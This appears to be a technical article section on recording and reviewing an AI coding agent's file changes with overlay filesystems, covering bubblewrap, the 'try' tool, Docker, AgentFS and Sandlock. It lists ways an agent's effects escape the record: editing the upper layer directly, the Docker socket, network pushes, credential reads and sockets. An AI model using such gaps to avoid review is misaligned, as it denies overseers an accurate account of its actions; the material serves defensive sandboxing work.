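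An overlay over the whole visible filesystem captures the edit to `~/.bashrc` as well. It also captures caches, logs and the agent's session history, which a reviewer will want to filter out. Discarding the upper layer discards that history and any login token the agent renewed during the session.

A container usually has an upper layer already. Docker normally runs each container on an overlay, with the image as the lower layer. But people usually bring the project into the container with a bind mount, and writes through a bind mount go to the original directory. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), a paper on a sandbox for AI agents, sums up Docker's filesystem as "overlay + bind". In such a container, the upper layer contains newly installed system packages but not the agent's edits to the source code.

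Copying the project into a running container makes every project file look new, because the copy itself goes into the upper layer. Building the project into the image avoids this, since the original files are then part of the lower layer. Another way is to mount an overlay over the project on the host and bind-mount its merged view into the container. The container's writes to the project then go into that overlay's upper layer on the host.

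| Change | Overlay over the project | Overlay over the whole filesystem | Container, project bind-mounted | Container, project in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to `src/main.c` | In the upper layer | In the upper layer | In the real project | In the upper layer |
| New hook in `.git/hooks/` | In the upper layer | In the upper layer | In the real project | In the upper layer |
| New line in `~/.bashrc` | In the real file, or blocked | In the upper layer | In the upper layer, for the container's own `~/.bashrc` | In the upper layer, for the container's own `~/.bashrc` |
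| System package installed as root | On the real system, or blocked | In the upper layer | In the upper layer | In the upper layer |

The kernel lists the overlay's mount options in `/proc/PID/mountinfo` on the host, where `PID` is the ID of any process in the container. The `upperdir` option gives the path of the container's upper layer.

### A small setup with bubblewrap

Bubblewrap is a sandboxing program that builds a private filesystem view from command-line options and usually runs without root. Arch Linux's *bwrap*, its manual page, describes several overlay options. This command runs a program called `my-agent` with an overlay over the project `~/app`:

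```
mkdir -p ~/s1/upper ~/s1/work
bwrap --ro-bind / / --dev /dev --proc /proc --tmpfs /tmp \
  --overlay-src ~/app --overlay ~/s1/upper ~/s1/work ~/app \
  --tmpfs ~/s1 --unshare-pid --die-with-parent \
  --chdir ~/app my-agent
```

The first option makes the whole filesystem visible but read-only. `--overlay-src` sets the lower layer, and `--overlay` sets the upper layer, the work directory and where the merged view appears. `--tmpfs ~/s1` covers the session's directory with an empty one, so the agent doesn't see the upper layer. An agent that has to save settings in, say, `~/.my-agent` also needs `--bind ~/.my-agent ~/.my-agent`, and its writes there bypass the upper layer.

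Two similar options don't leave a layer that anyone can read afterwards. With `--tmp-overlay`, writes go to memory, in a place that neither the host nor the sandboxed program can reach, and disappear when the sandbox ends. With `--ro-overlay`, the merged view is read-only. If there are several lower layers, Bubblewrap puts the first `--overlay-src` at the bottom of the stack, while the kernel's `lowerdir` option puts the first directory at the top.

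No directory given to `--overlay-src` or `--overlay` may contain another. The upper layer therefore can't be inside the project, and `/` can't be the lower layer if the upper layer is anywhere in the same tree. According to Arch Linux, the kernel doesn't always reject directories that break this rule, and the overlay's behaviour is undefined when it accepts them.

### How `try` covers the whole filesystem

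The tool `try` avoids the restriction by mounting a separate overlay for each top-level directory. Lamprou and colleagues presented it at the operating-systems conference OSDI in 2026. They designed it to contain mistakes and accidents, and exclude programs that deliberately try to get around it. Its setup works as follows:

1. `try` creates a session directory, or uses one that the user names. If that directory is itself on an overlay, as often happens inside a Docker container, `try` mounts a tmpfs (a filesystem in memory) over it, because OverlayFS can't keep its upper layer on another overlay.
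2. For each top-level directory, such as `/etc`, `/home` and `/usr`, it creates an upper directory, a work directory and a mount point.
3. It enters new user, process and mount namespaces. The user namespace gives it root-like rights that are valid only inside, which is enough to mount overlays without being root on the host. The process namespace gives the session its own set of process numbers, and its processes can't signal any others.
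4. It mounts the overlays one by one. If a mount fails because another filesystem is mounted somewhere below the directory, it uses a program called mergerfs, as explained below.
5. It adds `/proc` and a few device files such as `/dev/null`.
6. It enters another new namespace, makes the collected mount points the root directory, and runs the command.

Every file copied up to the tmpfs in step 1 takes up memory, so an agent that opens a 10 GB disk image for writing could exhaust it.

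The problem in step 4 comes from submounts. Suppose `/home` is on the main disk and a second disk is mounted at `/home/ana/data`. An overlay with `/home` as its lower layer leaves out the second disk and shows whatever the main disk has in the `data` directory. That directory is usually empty, but it could hold files that the mount was hiding. An unprivileged user isn't allowed to uncover them, so the overlay mount fails. If root mounts the overlay, the kernel reports no error, and the agent finds `data` empty. `try` uses `mergerfs` to present `/home` and everything mounted below it as one filesystem, which becomes the lower layer.

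Separate overlays also add mount boundaries that the agent wouldn't meet without them. Moving a file from `/tmp` to `/home` crosses mounts, so a direct rename fails with `EXDEV` even if both directories are on the same disk. Hard links between the two directories fail too.

`try` can also hide files from the agent. It puts an extra layer of whiteouts just above the lower layer, so a credentials file such as `.env` seems not to exist. If the agent then creates its own `.env`, the file is new from the agent's view, but applying it would overwrite the user's original. A change list should therefore compare it with the original and report it as changed.

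The user namespace contains only the user's own account, which appears as root. The agent can't switch to another account or work on files that belong to other users, so installing a database server that runs under a separate account may fail. Because root ignores write permissions, the agent can also overwrite the user's read-only files without changing their permissions first. Some programs, including the package manager `npm`, behave differently when they run as root. A session under `try` can therefore go differently from the same session outside it, even though the upper layer correctly records what happened inside.

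### What `try` costs

Lamprou and colleagues tested `try` on 25 workloads, five for each of five uses. They ran them on an 8-core Xeon machine with 64 GB of memory and Linux 6.1, and compared the times with a normal run and with Docker. The workloads closest to an agent session are five scripts that ChatGPT wrote for tasks drawn from a survey of how people use language models:

| Script | What it does | Time with `try`, relative to a normal run |
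|---|---|---|
| `order` | Sorts a file of 10 million lines | 1.1 |
| `archive` | Searches 100 directories of 10,000 files each for `.txt` files | 1.3 |
| `crawl` | Updates the timestamps of 10,000 files | 1.4 |
| `fresh` | Compresses 10,000 files of 10 KB | 1.8 |
| `logs` | Searches a file of 10 million lines for errors | 1.9 |

The paper attributes the higher figures to scripts that work on many files and so cause many copy-ups. This fits `fresh` and `crawl`, but not `logs`, which has the highest figure and searches a single file. The fixed startup time of `try` may explain the `logs` figure. A trivial command takes 165 ms under `try`, and adding that to a search that normally takes 180 ms would make it 1.9 times as long.

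Of those 165 ms, mounting the overlays takes 42 ms and creating the directories 37 ms. Mounting the device files takes 19 ms and unmounting them 26 ms. The other 41 ms are spent starting `try`, entering and leaving the namespaces, and running the command itself. This delay occurs once if the whole agent session runs inside one overlay, but if the harness wrapped each command separately, 500 commands would take about 80 seconds longer.

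Ending a session can take longer than starting one. In a test that created 10,000 files of 16 bytes each, the run took 11 seconds, including 6.3 seconds to leave the namespace. Lamprou and colleagues attribute this to the number of files in the upper layer that `try` has to go through. But they also say that the kernel unmounts the overlays at this stage. Unmounting normally makes the kernel write unsaved data to disk, so some of the 6.3 seconds may be disk time. Writing five 1 GB files took 9.2 seconds in total, without a similar delay at the end. An agent that runs `npm install` can easily create tens of thousands of small files, so a harness should allow for the delay at the end of the session.

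Under `try`, git hooks in five open-source projects took 1.0 to 1.3 times as long as usual. Short commands such as `cp` and `rm` took up to 8.3 times as long, because the fixed overhead is large compared with a few milliseconds of work and `try` was also logging their file accesses.

`try` did much better against Docker, running up to 225.7 times faster, mostly because of the test design. The Docker runs had to copy all the input files into a container and the results back out, which for `archive` meant a million files. Most people would use a bind mount instead, but then the container's upper layer would contain none of the project's changes.

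To check correctness, the researchers ran each workload with and without `try`, applied the changes, and compared checksums of the entire filesystem tree. The results matched in all 25 cases. This is good evidence that nothing gets lost between the agent's writes and the final files, but weaker evidence for metadata, since a checksum normally covers a file's contents. For `crawl`, which changes only timestamps, matching contents would prove very little. None of the workloads was a long agent session with background servers and a user editing the same project, the conditions in which an upper layer is most likely to be misleading.

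### The lower layer must not change

A change list is made by comparing the upper layer with the lower one, so it is correct only if the lower layer hasn't changed since the session began. Brown writes that changes to the underlying filesystems are "not allowed" while the overlay is mounted, but the kernel doesn't stop a user from saving a file in the original project. If that happens, the overlay's behaviour is undefined, according to the documentation, although it won't crash or deadlock.

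Even if the overlay keeps working, the comparison can go wrong:

| What the agent did | What the user then did to the original | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Edited `main.c` | Added a function to `main.c` | Changed, and the agent seems to have removed the function |
| Created `notes.txt` | Created another `notes.txt` | Changed instead of created |
| Edited `old.c` | Deleted `old.c` | Created instead of changed |
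| Deleted `README.md` | Deleted `README.md` | No entry |

The first row is the most harmful, because applying the agent's version would delete the user's work.

The safest approach is to use a snapshot of the project as the lower layer. On a filesystem that can clone files, such as Btrfs, a snapshot takes little time or space, and the user can keep working in the original. The snapshot has to stay unchanged until the list is complete. For some mounts, Brown permits changes to the lower layer once the overlay is unmounted. The overlay will then work when it is mounted again, but comparing the upper layer with the changed snapshot would still give wrong results.

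An overlay over the whole filesystem can't fully meet this condition, because other programs constantly write logs, caches and browser data to the live system. Most of these files never get an upper copy and so never appear in the list. The ones to worry about are those that both the agent and someone else changed. To find them, run this outside the session, with the time at which it began:

```
find ~/app -newerct '2026-12-05 10:00'
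```

It prints every file and directory whose change time is later than that. Adding or deleting a file updates the change time of the directory that contains it, so a deletion also puts that directory in the output. A person should look at any path that is in both this output and the change list.

### All session processes must have stopped

Agents often start development servers, file watchers and test runners in the background. If one is still running while a script reads the upper layer, the script may read a half-written file or miss a later change.

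If the session runs in its own process namespace, then when the first process in the namespace ends, the kernel kills all the others, including those that have detached from their terminal. Without the namespace, the harness has to find every child process itself and can easily miss a background process started with `nohup` or `setsid`.

According to Arch Linux, the first process in a Bubblewrap sandbox is a small helper that reports the agent's exit status as soon as the agent ends but keeps running until no other process is left. A script that waits for `bwrap` to finish could therefore start reading the upper layer while a development server is still writing to it. The `--die-with-parent` option prevents this by killing everything in the sandbox once `bwrap` ends.

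Unmounting the overlay is a useful extra check, because an ordinary `umount` fails with a "busy" error if a process still has a file open there. `umount -l` skips this check. It removes the mount from view and lets running processes continue to write.

The script doesn't have to wait for data to reach the disk, because once a process has written data, every reader on the same machine sees it, even if the kernel still holds it only in memory.

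### The agent must not reach the upper layer

The kernel keeps ordinary use of the merged view from damaging the upper layer, but it doesn't hide the upper directory. If the agent can find that directory at another path, it can edit the files there or remove deletion markers. Brown counts such direct changes as undefined behaviour too if they are made while the overlay is mounted.

An agent can do this without malicious intent. For example, an agent that runs out of disk space may search for large directories, find `/srv/s1/upper` with 10 GB of copied files in it, and delete those files to make room.

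Bubblewrap and `try` keep the agent from reaching the upper layer directly by giving it a different root directory. If the agent runs as an ordinary user in an overlay that root has mounted, file permissions are enough. The directory that contains the upper layer can belong to root with mode 700, and the kernel will still write the agent's changes there because it uses the credentials of whoever mounted the overlay. The upper directory needs the same owner and permissions as the project because the top directory of the merged view takes its metadata from it. An agent with root privileges on the host can bypass both protections.

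### Each session needs its own upper layer

Any number of overlays can share a lower layer, so ten agents can work on one project at the same time. Each agent's overlay needs its own upper layer and work directory. Brown warns that if two mounts share either one, the second "may fail with EBUSY", and that the overlay's behaviour is undefined if the mount succeeds.

The kernel refuses the second mount if `index=on` is set, but with `index=off` it only writes a warning to the kernel log and continues. A harness should therefore create a new directory for each session rather than rely on an error message.

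A second session can reuse the first one's upper layer after the first has ended, but the layer will then hold the combined changes of both. If the second session should continue from the results of the first, it is better to add the first upper layer to the stack of lower layers and start with an empty upper layer. `try` does this with `-L`, and bubblewrap with a second `--overlay-src`. The new upper layer then contains only the second session's changes, and it has to be compared with the whole stack of lower layers.

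Several agents inside one session, such as a main agent and its subagents, can safely share a mount, but the upper layer won't show which of them changed a file.

### Volatile mounts

With the `volatile` option, the kernel skips requests to flush data to disk, so the upper layer may be incomplete after a crash. The kernel marks this risk by creating the directory `work/incompat/volatile` inside the work directory, and it refuses to mount the overlay again while that directory exists.

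A script that reads the upper layer directly never mounts it, so it won't get that error and has to look for the directory itself. The directory also remains after a clean shutdown, so finding it doesn't prove that anything is wrong. The script should also check whether the machine crashed or restarted before the layer was read. Linux creates a new random identifier at every start, in `/proc/sys/kernel/random/boot_id`. If the harness saves this identifier when the session begins and it hasn't changed when the script reads the upper layer, the machine didn't restart in between.

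If a disk error prevents the kernel from writing some of the data to the upper filesystem, every later flush request on a volatile mount returns an error, and according to Brown the mount doesn't recover. A harness can check for this by requesting a flush just before the session ends, for instance with `sync -f` on a file in the merged view. An error means the record may be damaged.

### What agent tools do in late 2026

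Several widely used tools leave no upper layer. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agent Codex runs commands on the user's own machine with limits on file and network access. In its default mode for local work, which OpenAI's *Sandbox* calls `workspace-write`, the agent edits project files directly. In February 2026, viyatb-oai (2026, *linux sandbox*) added bubblewrap to Codex with "explicit writable roots", a list of directories that the agent may change. By April, bubblewrap had become the default on Linux, according to a later copy of the same source directory (*linux sandbox*, 2026). Bubblewrap can mount overlays, but Codex uses it to restrict where the agent writes, not to collect those writes.

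A user can set up the overlay outside Codex and start Codex inside the merged view. Codex's own sandbox then gives the agent access to directories in that view, and the agent's writes still go to the upper layer. If the outer sandbox uses bubblewrap's `--disable-userns` option, Codex can't create the namespaces it needs.

Docker's sandbox product runs each agent in a small virtual machine. By default, `sbx run` shares the current directory with the machine, so the agent's changes appear in the real project immediately. In clone mode, the project is read-only and the agent works on a private git clone, from which the user later fetches commits. This protects the original, but the fetched commits don't include files that the agent never committed or that git ignores. A user could set up an overlay inside the virtual machine, but the agent can use `sudo` there and could reach the upper layer.

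AgentFS, made by the database company Turso, collects an agent's changes in an upper layer stored in a SQLite database. Its command `agentfs run claude` starts Claude Code with an overlay over the current directory. On Linux, AgentFS uses FUSE, which lets an ordinary program act as a filesystem, and on macOS it runs a local NFS server. Turso's *AgentFS with copy-on-write overlay filesystem* shows an agent deleting `README.md` while `git status` in the real project reports no change.

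Someone reviewing an AgentFS session queries a database instead of searching for device files and extended attributes. Turso gives this query for deletions:

```
SELECT * FROM fs_inode WHERE whiteout = 1;
```

Turso's article describes a separate whiteout table, but its documentation describes a column in `fs_inode`, so a script should check the schema of the version in use. The query needs no special privileges on the host, and copying the database keeps the deletion markers, which copying an upper directory can lose. The script must still compare each changed file with the original, because Turso stores a full copy of a file after the first write to it. The documentation's estimate of about 1 MB of storage for 1 MB of changes in a 10 GB project is therefore right only if the changed files are small.

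AgentFS stores changes to the current directory in a database and makes most of the rest of the filesystem read-only. The exceptions in the article's example are `~/.claude`, `~/.claude.json`, `~/.local` and `~/.npm`, and `/tmp` also stays writable. Changes to these paths go to the real files, not the database. `~/.local` matters most because it often contains programs the user runs, and an agent could replace one with no record of it in the database.

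Sandlock, the sandbox by Wang and Zheng, works without a mount. Linux can pause a process when it makes certain requests to the kernel and let a supervising program answer instead of the kernel. Sandlock's supervisor intercepts requests to open, delete, rename or list files, redirects writes to an upper directory, and combines both layers when the agent lists a directory. When the command ends, the user can apply the changes, discard them, or keep them for inspection. A second version uses BranchFS, a filesystem with its own copy-on-write branches, so file operations don't have to go through the supervisor.

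Sandlock needs no root privileges and adds about 5 ms to the start of a command, which is fast enough to give every command its own upper directory. Doing the same with `try` would add 165 ms per command. The paper's other performance results don't measure the speed of the copy-on-write mode, because they come from the database server Redis running under Sandlock's default static rules, which the kernel enforces without the supervisor. The closest figure is for network messages that pass through the supervisor, where a round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds. If the delay for each file operation were about the same, an `npm install` with a million of them would take an extra 35 seconds. The paper's ten effectiveness tests checked whether Sandlock blocks forbidden access, not whether its upper directory is complete.

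Sandlock's supervisor and AgentFS each record deletions in their own way, so a script written for OverlayFS markers won't read either correctly. The comparison and the four conditions stay the same, since a user who edits the original project during the session will make the results unreliable with any of these tools.

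## Which effects of a session never reach the upper layer?

The upper layer records a change only if a process makes it through the overlay mount. If the agent writes through another mount, the change goes to that mount's files instead. Sending an email or reading a password changes no file, so it leaves no entry either. The change list doesn't show that these effects are missing, so whoever runs the session has to look for them separately.

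### Other mounts

Suppose a container's root filesystem is an overlay, and the user's project is bind-mounted at `/work`. When the agent edits `/work/src/main.c`, the kernel follows the path into the bind mount and changes the file on the host, without using either layer of the overlay.

A session with its own mount namespace can still change files on the host if the namespace is poorly configured. This is because a new namespace starts with a copy of the parent's mounts, as a Red Hat article explains.

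| Kind of mount or file | Example | Where the change goes | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bind mount | The agent edits `/work/src/main.c` | The original project | `docker inspect`, or the mount list below |
| Container volume | A database server in the container adds a record | Docker's storage on the host | `docker inspect` and `docker volume ls` |
| tmpfs | The agent saves a script in `/tmp` | Memory, until the mount is gone | Type `tmpfs` in the mount list |
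| Submount with its own mount in the session | The agent edits a file on a second disk at `/home/ana/data` | The second disk | Its own line in the mount list |
| Device file | The agent loads new firmware onto a circuit board through `/dev/ttyUSB0` | The board | `find /dev -type c -o -type b` |

Bind mounts matter most here because they often hold the project itself. According to Docker's *Bind mounts*, they have write access to the host's files by default. Docker's agent sandboxes also have this access in their default mode. Hard links can let changes outside the shared directory bypass the upper layer too. Docker warns that if a file in the project is a hard link to a file elsewhere, the agent can change that other file through the project path. An overlay with `index=off` would prevent this.

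Symbolic links can also lead out of an overlay. If a project contains a link `logs` to `/var/log/app` and the overlay covers only the project, anything the agent writes under `logs` goes to `/var/log/app`. This command lists a project's links and their targets:

```
find ~/app -type l -printf '%p -> %l\n'
```

A plain overlay leaves submounts out and `try` merges them in, so neither lets writes to submounts bypass the upper layer. Writes do bypass it when a harness mounts the second disk into the session separately. They can also bypass it under a bind mount that looks read-only. On kernels older than 5.12, Docker makes the bind mount itself read-only but leaves its submounts writable. With the option `bind-recursive=readonly`, Docker reports an error on such a kernel instead.

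Device files usually matter less, because most sandboxes provide only harmless ones such as `/dev/null`. An agent that works on hardware needs access to real devices, and if it flashes new firmware to a board, discarding the upper layer won't restore the old version. If root could write directly to the disk that holds the lower layer, it could even change that layer's files without going through any mount.

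### Why `docker diff` can be empty

If an agent rewrites 200 source files in a project mounted at `/work`, `docker diff` may print nothing afterwards. It may print one line, `A /work`, if the image had no `/work` directory and Docker created an empty one to hold the mount.

As Docker documents, the command lists changes in the container's own filesystem, but the project is in the host's filesystem. The comparison leaves out the bind mount, so Docker finds only an empty directory at `/work`.

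Volumes have the same effect and are easier to overlook, because an image can declare one without the user asking for it. The official MongoDB image keeps its database in a volume. If someone starts a container from it, inserts a record and runs `docker diff`, the output can include the client's history file, `/root/.dbshell`, but none of the database files.

Docker notes that `docker commit` also leaves out all data in mounted volumes, so an image saved as a backup before a review would contain neither the database nor the bind-mounted project.

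The `Mounts` section of a container's `docker inspect` output lists the bind mounts and volumes that `docker diff` omits, with the source and destination of each. `"RW": true` means that the container can write to that mount.

Comparing a volume with its earlier state requires a copy from before the session, unless the volume was new when the session started. According to Docker's page on volumes, when Docker mounts an empty volume, it normally first copies in whatever the image has at that path. The image therefore serves as the earlier version of a new volume.

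### Files opened before the overlay was mounted

When a process opens a file, the kernel gives it a file descriptor, a number that keeps referring to that file even if the path later leads somewhere else. A process that opened a file before an overlay was mounted over its directory can therefore keep writing to the original file.

This happens most easily with redirected output. If a user in `~/app` starts a session with `bwrap ... my-agent > agent.log`, the user's shell opens `agent.log` before bubblewrap starts, so the agent's output goes to the real project, although every other write to `~/app` goes to the upper layer. `try`, by Lamprou and colleagues, behaves the same way because it connects the session's standard output to the one outside.

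The upper layer can miss more changes when a process's working directory was set before the mount. If a shell is already in `~/app` when someone mounts an overlay there, the shell stays in the original directory, so `echo test > notes.txt` writes to the real project instead of the upper layer. The prompt shows the same path whether the shell is in the original directory or the merged view. Running `cd ~/app` again moves the shell into the merged view, but mounting the overlay before starting any of the session's processes is safer.

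To check a running process for old file descriptors, compare the mount IDs of its open files with those in its mount list:

```
grep mnt_id /proc/PID/fdinfo/*
cut -d ' ' -f 1 /proc/PID/mountinfo
```

An ID that appears only in the first output belongs to something outside the session's mounts, which is normal for pipes, sockets and the terminal. `ls -l /proc/PID/fd` shows whether an item with such an ID is an ordinary file.

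### A list of the session's mounts

The file `/proc/self/mountinfo` lists every mount that the process reading it can see. This script sorts them into three groups, assuming that the session's overlay is at `~/app`:

```
awk -v dev="$(mountpoint -d "$HOME/app")" '{
  for (i = 7; $i != "-"; i++) ;
  if ($6 ~ /^ro/ || $(i+3) ~ /^ro/) mark = "read-only"
  else if ($3 == dev)               mark = "recorded"
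  else                              mark = "unrecorded"
  print mark, $(i+1), $5
}' /proc/self/mountinfo
```

Each line of `mountinfo` has a variable number of fields in the middle, so the script first finds the hyphen that ends them. It then checks whether the mount or its filesystem is read-only. If neither is, it compares the mount's device number with the overlay's. It doesn't rely on the type `overlay` because a container's root filesystem is often a different overlay with its own upper layer.

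The script has to run inside the session, since the host has a different mount list. With the bubblewrap setup from the previous section, the user can save it as a file and run it in place of `my-agent`. For a session that also has the writable settings directory `~/.my-agent`, the output would include these mounts:

| Mark | Type | Mount point | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | ext4 | `/` | The agent can read files here but not change them |
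| Read-only | tmpfs | `/run` | The same, but its sockets still accept connections |
| Recorded | overlay | `/home/ana/app` | Changes go to the upper layer |
| Unrecorded | ext4 | `/home/ana/.my-agent` | Changes go to the real files |
| Unrecorded | tmpfs | `/tmp` | Files disappear when the session ends |
| Unrecorded | proc | `/proc` | Writes can change kernel settings, if the agent has the privileges |

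If a path appears twice, the later mount covers the earlier one. In a container, the list also includes small mounts missing from the `Mounts` section of `docker inspect`, such as `/etc/resolv.conf`, which tells programs which DNS servers to use. If an agent edits that file to fix a network problem, the edit doesn't appear in `docker diff`.

The list of mounts can change during a session. An agent with enough privileges can add mounts, and some propagation settings let a disk that the user connects on the host appear inside the session. Running the script at the beginning and end catches mounts that exist when it runs, but misses any that a process created and removed in between or that existed only in a child process's own namespace.

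### Sockets and programs outside the session

A Unix socket lets two processes on the same machine exchange data. It usually has a name in the filesystem, such as `/run/docker.sock`, but the data isn't written to a file there. The process that receives a request carries it out with its own privileges and its own view of the filesystem. If that process runs outside the session, its file changes don't go through the session's overlay.

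Changes made through a container daemon are the most serious example. If an agent can reach the host's Docker socket, it can have the host's daemon create a new container. That container's files go into Docker's own storage, and if the container has access to host directories, it can change those too. Docker describes mounting this socket into a container as giving an agent "full access to your environment". The session's upper layer may contain the `compose.yaml` file that the agent wrote, but nothing that the new containers did. Running `docker ps -a` and `docker volume ls` before and after the session shows which containers and volumes are new, but won't show any that the agent created and then removed.

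The upper layer doesn't contain changes an agent makes through a database server that was running before the session, and these may be the changes that matter most. If an agent connects to PostgreSQL through its local socket and deletes a table, the server changes its data files directly and the change list stays empty. The only record is in the database's logs, if someone has turned on logging for such statements. If the agent instead starts its own server inside the session and keeps the data in the merged view, the files do go to the upper layer. So do changes to an SQLite database there, because SQLite has no server and the agent's own process writes the file.

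A credential agent, such as `ssh-agent`, keeps private keys in memory and uses them when a program sends a request. The program can then log in to a server or sign a commit without ever receiving the key. Docker's sandboxes forward the user's SSH agent by default. A login through the SSH agent leaves no file behind, and usually only the server logs it.

A read-only mount prevents the agent from deleting or replacing a socket but not from connecting to it. In the bubblewrap setup, the agent can therefore connect to many of the host's sockets if file permissions allow it. Running `find / -type s` inside the session lists the sockets that have names in the filesystem. Linux also has abstract sockets, whose names exist only in a network namespace. `ss -xl` lists both kinds and puts `@` before the abstract ones.

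An agent's tools can also run outside the session. Many agents use servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to tools. Local MCP servers registered through Docker's gateway run on the host, outside the sandbox, so any files they edit or containers they start are on the host too.

The harness itself can also run outside the overlay. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes in which the agent runs normally on a Mac and sends its commands to a separate Linux sandbox. The example for the agent Pi turns off Pi's built-in tools, presumably because they would otherwise read and edit files directly on the Mac. Similarly, if a harness runs only its shell commands in an overlay, edits made with its own file tools would bypass the upper layer.

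According to Docker's documentation, a process in a local sandbox can also put text on the host's clipboard. Docker therefore advises users who have run untrusted code to check the clipboard before pasting.

### The network

An agent can change things on other machines, and the upper layer contains at most a side effect of the request:

| What the agent did | What may remain in the upper layer | What discarding the layer leaves in place |
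|---|---|---|
| Pushed a branch with `git push` | A new value in `.git/refs/remotes/` and a line in git's log for that reference | The commits on the server |
| Published a package | A changed version number and perhaps a log in the package manager's cache | The published package |
| Called a web API with `curl` | Nothing, unless it saved the response | Whatever the service did |
| Ran a migration on a remote database | The migration script, if the agent wrote one | The new database structure |

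Git leaves the most useful trace. After a push to a configured remote, it records locally where the remote branch now points. A `git fetch` changes the same file, so finding that file in the change list doesn't prove that the agent pushed. The reference log can prove a push, because git normally writes "update by push" there. This trace may be missing if the overlay doesn't cover `.git` or the agent pushed directly to a URL.

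Discarding the upper layer can make matters worse by removing the local evidence. Suppose an agent raises a package's version from 1.4.1 to 1.4.2, fixes a bug and publishes the result to npm. The user doesn't like the fix and discards the layer. The project is back at 1.4.1, but people can still download 1.4.2, and the user no longer has its source code. Publishing another 1.4.2 will fail because npm doesn't allow reusing a version number. It would have been better to keep the upper layer until the user had dealt with the published package.

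A remote database can become incompatible with the project in the same way. If the agent renames a column on a staging server and updates the code to match, discarding the layer restores the old code, which queries a column name that no longer exists.

Only a record made outside the overlay can show what went over the network. Willison's sandboxes have no network access by default. With the `--proxy` option, requests go through a program that allows only chosen hosts and keeps a log. A log of addresses shows that the agent contacted a server but may not show what it changed there.

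### Reads, processes and kernel settings

An agent can read `~/.aws/credentials` and send the contents to a stranger while leaving the change list empty. Zhong and colleagues point out that undoing changes doesn't help in this case, because reading a secret can't be undone. The only repair is to replace the password or key, and the user has to know that this is necessary.

Protecting the original files from changes doesn't keep them private. In the clone mode of Docker's sandboxes, the agent can't modify the user's repository but can read all of it, including a `.env` file that git ignores. An overlay has the same limitation, since the agent can read any file in the lower layer that file permissions allow.

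Hiding a secret before the session works better. Lamprou and colleagues tested this by adding code to git hooks in five open-source projects. The code tried to append `/etc/passwd` to `README.md`. When `try` hid `/etc/passwd`, the hooks couldn't read it, and the intended commits still went through. Hiding a file can therefore stop a known attack, but it doesn't protect a secret that nobody thought to list.

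YoloFS can ask the user before an agent reads a file. Its journal records each access that YoloFS asked about or blocked, but not reads that an existing rule allows, so it isn't a complete list of what the agent read.

The upper layer doesn't record running processes either. If an agent starts a web server, the upper layer may contain the server's log but won't show that the server is still running. Ending the session's process namespace kills every process inside it, but not containers or background services that an outside program started at the agent's request. Comparing the output of `docker ps` and `systemctl --user list-units` before and after the session can reveal these.

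Changes to the running kernel's settings also never reach the upper layer. The search engine Elasticsearch often needs a higher value of `vm.max_map_count`, so an agent with root privileges may run `sysctl -w vm.max_map_count=262144`. The command writes to a file under `/proc/sys` that is only an interface to a value in the kernel's memory. The new value applies to the whole machine until someone changes it or restarts the computer. Comparing the output of `sysctl -a` from before and after the session reveals such changes, although a few values, such as counters, change by themselves.

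### What can be done about the gaps

There are four main remedies, and a session will often need more than one of them:

| Remedy | What it does | Cost for ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the mount or socket | The agent can't use that route | Tools that depend on it stop working |
| Cut or filter the network | Requests fail unless a rule allows them | Package installation, `git fetch` and web searches may fail |
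| Put a second overlay on the extra mount | Changes there go to an upper layer too | More setup, and one more layer to compare |
| Report the gap beside the change list | The reviewer knows what to check | Almost none, but it prevents nothing |

**Removing a mount or socket** causes the least disruption when the agent doesn't need it. Few programming tasks require the user's SSH agent, and a read-only mount is enough for reference data. Removing too much causes unexpected problems. Covering `/run` with an empty directory hides most system sockets, but on many Linux systems it also breaks DNS lookups, because `/etc/resolv.conf` links to a file in `/run`.

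An agent that has to build container images can use its own daemon. Docker's sandboxes run a separate Docker Engine inside the virtual machine, so `docker build` works without access to the host's daemon. This engine doesn't have the host's images, so the first builds take longer and use more disk space.

Zhong and colleagues found that strict sandboxes can be counterproductive. In the reports they studied, sandboxes had blocked test suites, project builds and access to graphics processors. Some harnesses then offered to run the failed command without the sandbox, and after enough of these prompts, users turned the sandbox off. A sandbox that blocks daily work may therefore protect the user less than a milder one.

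**Cutting the network** is the only one of these remedies that stops both remote changes and leaks, and `try` does it with `-x`. The cut can't be complete if the agent runs inside the session and its language model runs on someone else's server, because the harness has to reach that server. Willison's design avoids this problem by keeping the agent outside the sandbox, so only its commands lose the network. `npm install` still fails unless the packages are already in a local cache.

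A list of permitted hosts is a compromise, but it usually can't allow reads from a host while blocking writes to it. If `github.com` is on the list so that the agent can fetch code, the agent can also push code there if it has a credential. Giving the session a read-only credential helps. Docker's and Willison's proxies can also add API keys to requests as they leave the sandbox, so the agent never sees the keys and can't copy them. It can still do anything the keys permit through the proxy.

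Lamprou and colleagues report on students who ran whole agent sessions inside `try` with the network on. The agents visited web pages and used email and messaging services. Their network access was "often" read-only, according to the paper. The students still found `try` useful because they could inspect all the resulting changes to local files before accepting them, especially when an agent had acted on misleading information from the web.

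The report supports using an overlay for sessions with network access, but it is short and doesn't give the number of students or sessions, or how often an agent sent something. "Often" also implies that some of the access wasn't read-only, and `try` couldn't hold back or recall a message. The students' experience applies more to research and programming tasks than to, say, an agent that answers customers' emails.

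**A second overlay** works well for an ordinary directory outside the project. To record changes to the agent's settings, the bubblewrap command from the previous section needs these options instead of `--bind ~/.my-agent ~/.my-agent`:

```
--overlay-src ~/.my-agent --overlay ~/s1/upper2 ~/s1/work2 ~/.my-agent
```

The two new directories under `~/s1` have to exist before the session starts. The agent's settings and login tokens then go to `upper2`, so the user has to apply that layer too or log in again next session. Moving a file between the two overlays is slower, as with any move across mounts.

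A simpler solution for `/tmp` is to replace `--tmpfs /tmp` with `--bind ~/s1/tmp /tmp`, which puts temporary files in a directory that survives the session. If that directory starts out empty, everything in it afterwards is new, so no comparison is needed. This approach uses disk space and keeps only the files that the agent didn't delete.

A second overlay is a poor fit for a running database because the server keeps changing the lower layer. A better option is to start a separate server inside the session with a copy of the data. This takes extra time and space, and a production database may be too big or too sensitive to copy.

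**Reporting the gap** is cheap enough to do every time. A harness can run the mount script at the start and end of the session and print a short note with the change list, for example:

```
Recorded:      /home/ana/app
Not recorded:  /home/ana/.my-agent (real files), /tmp (memory)
Sockets:       SSH agent
Network:       github.com and registry.npmjs.org; see proxy log
Readable:      ~/.aws/credentials
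```

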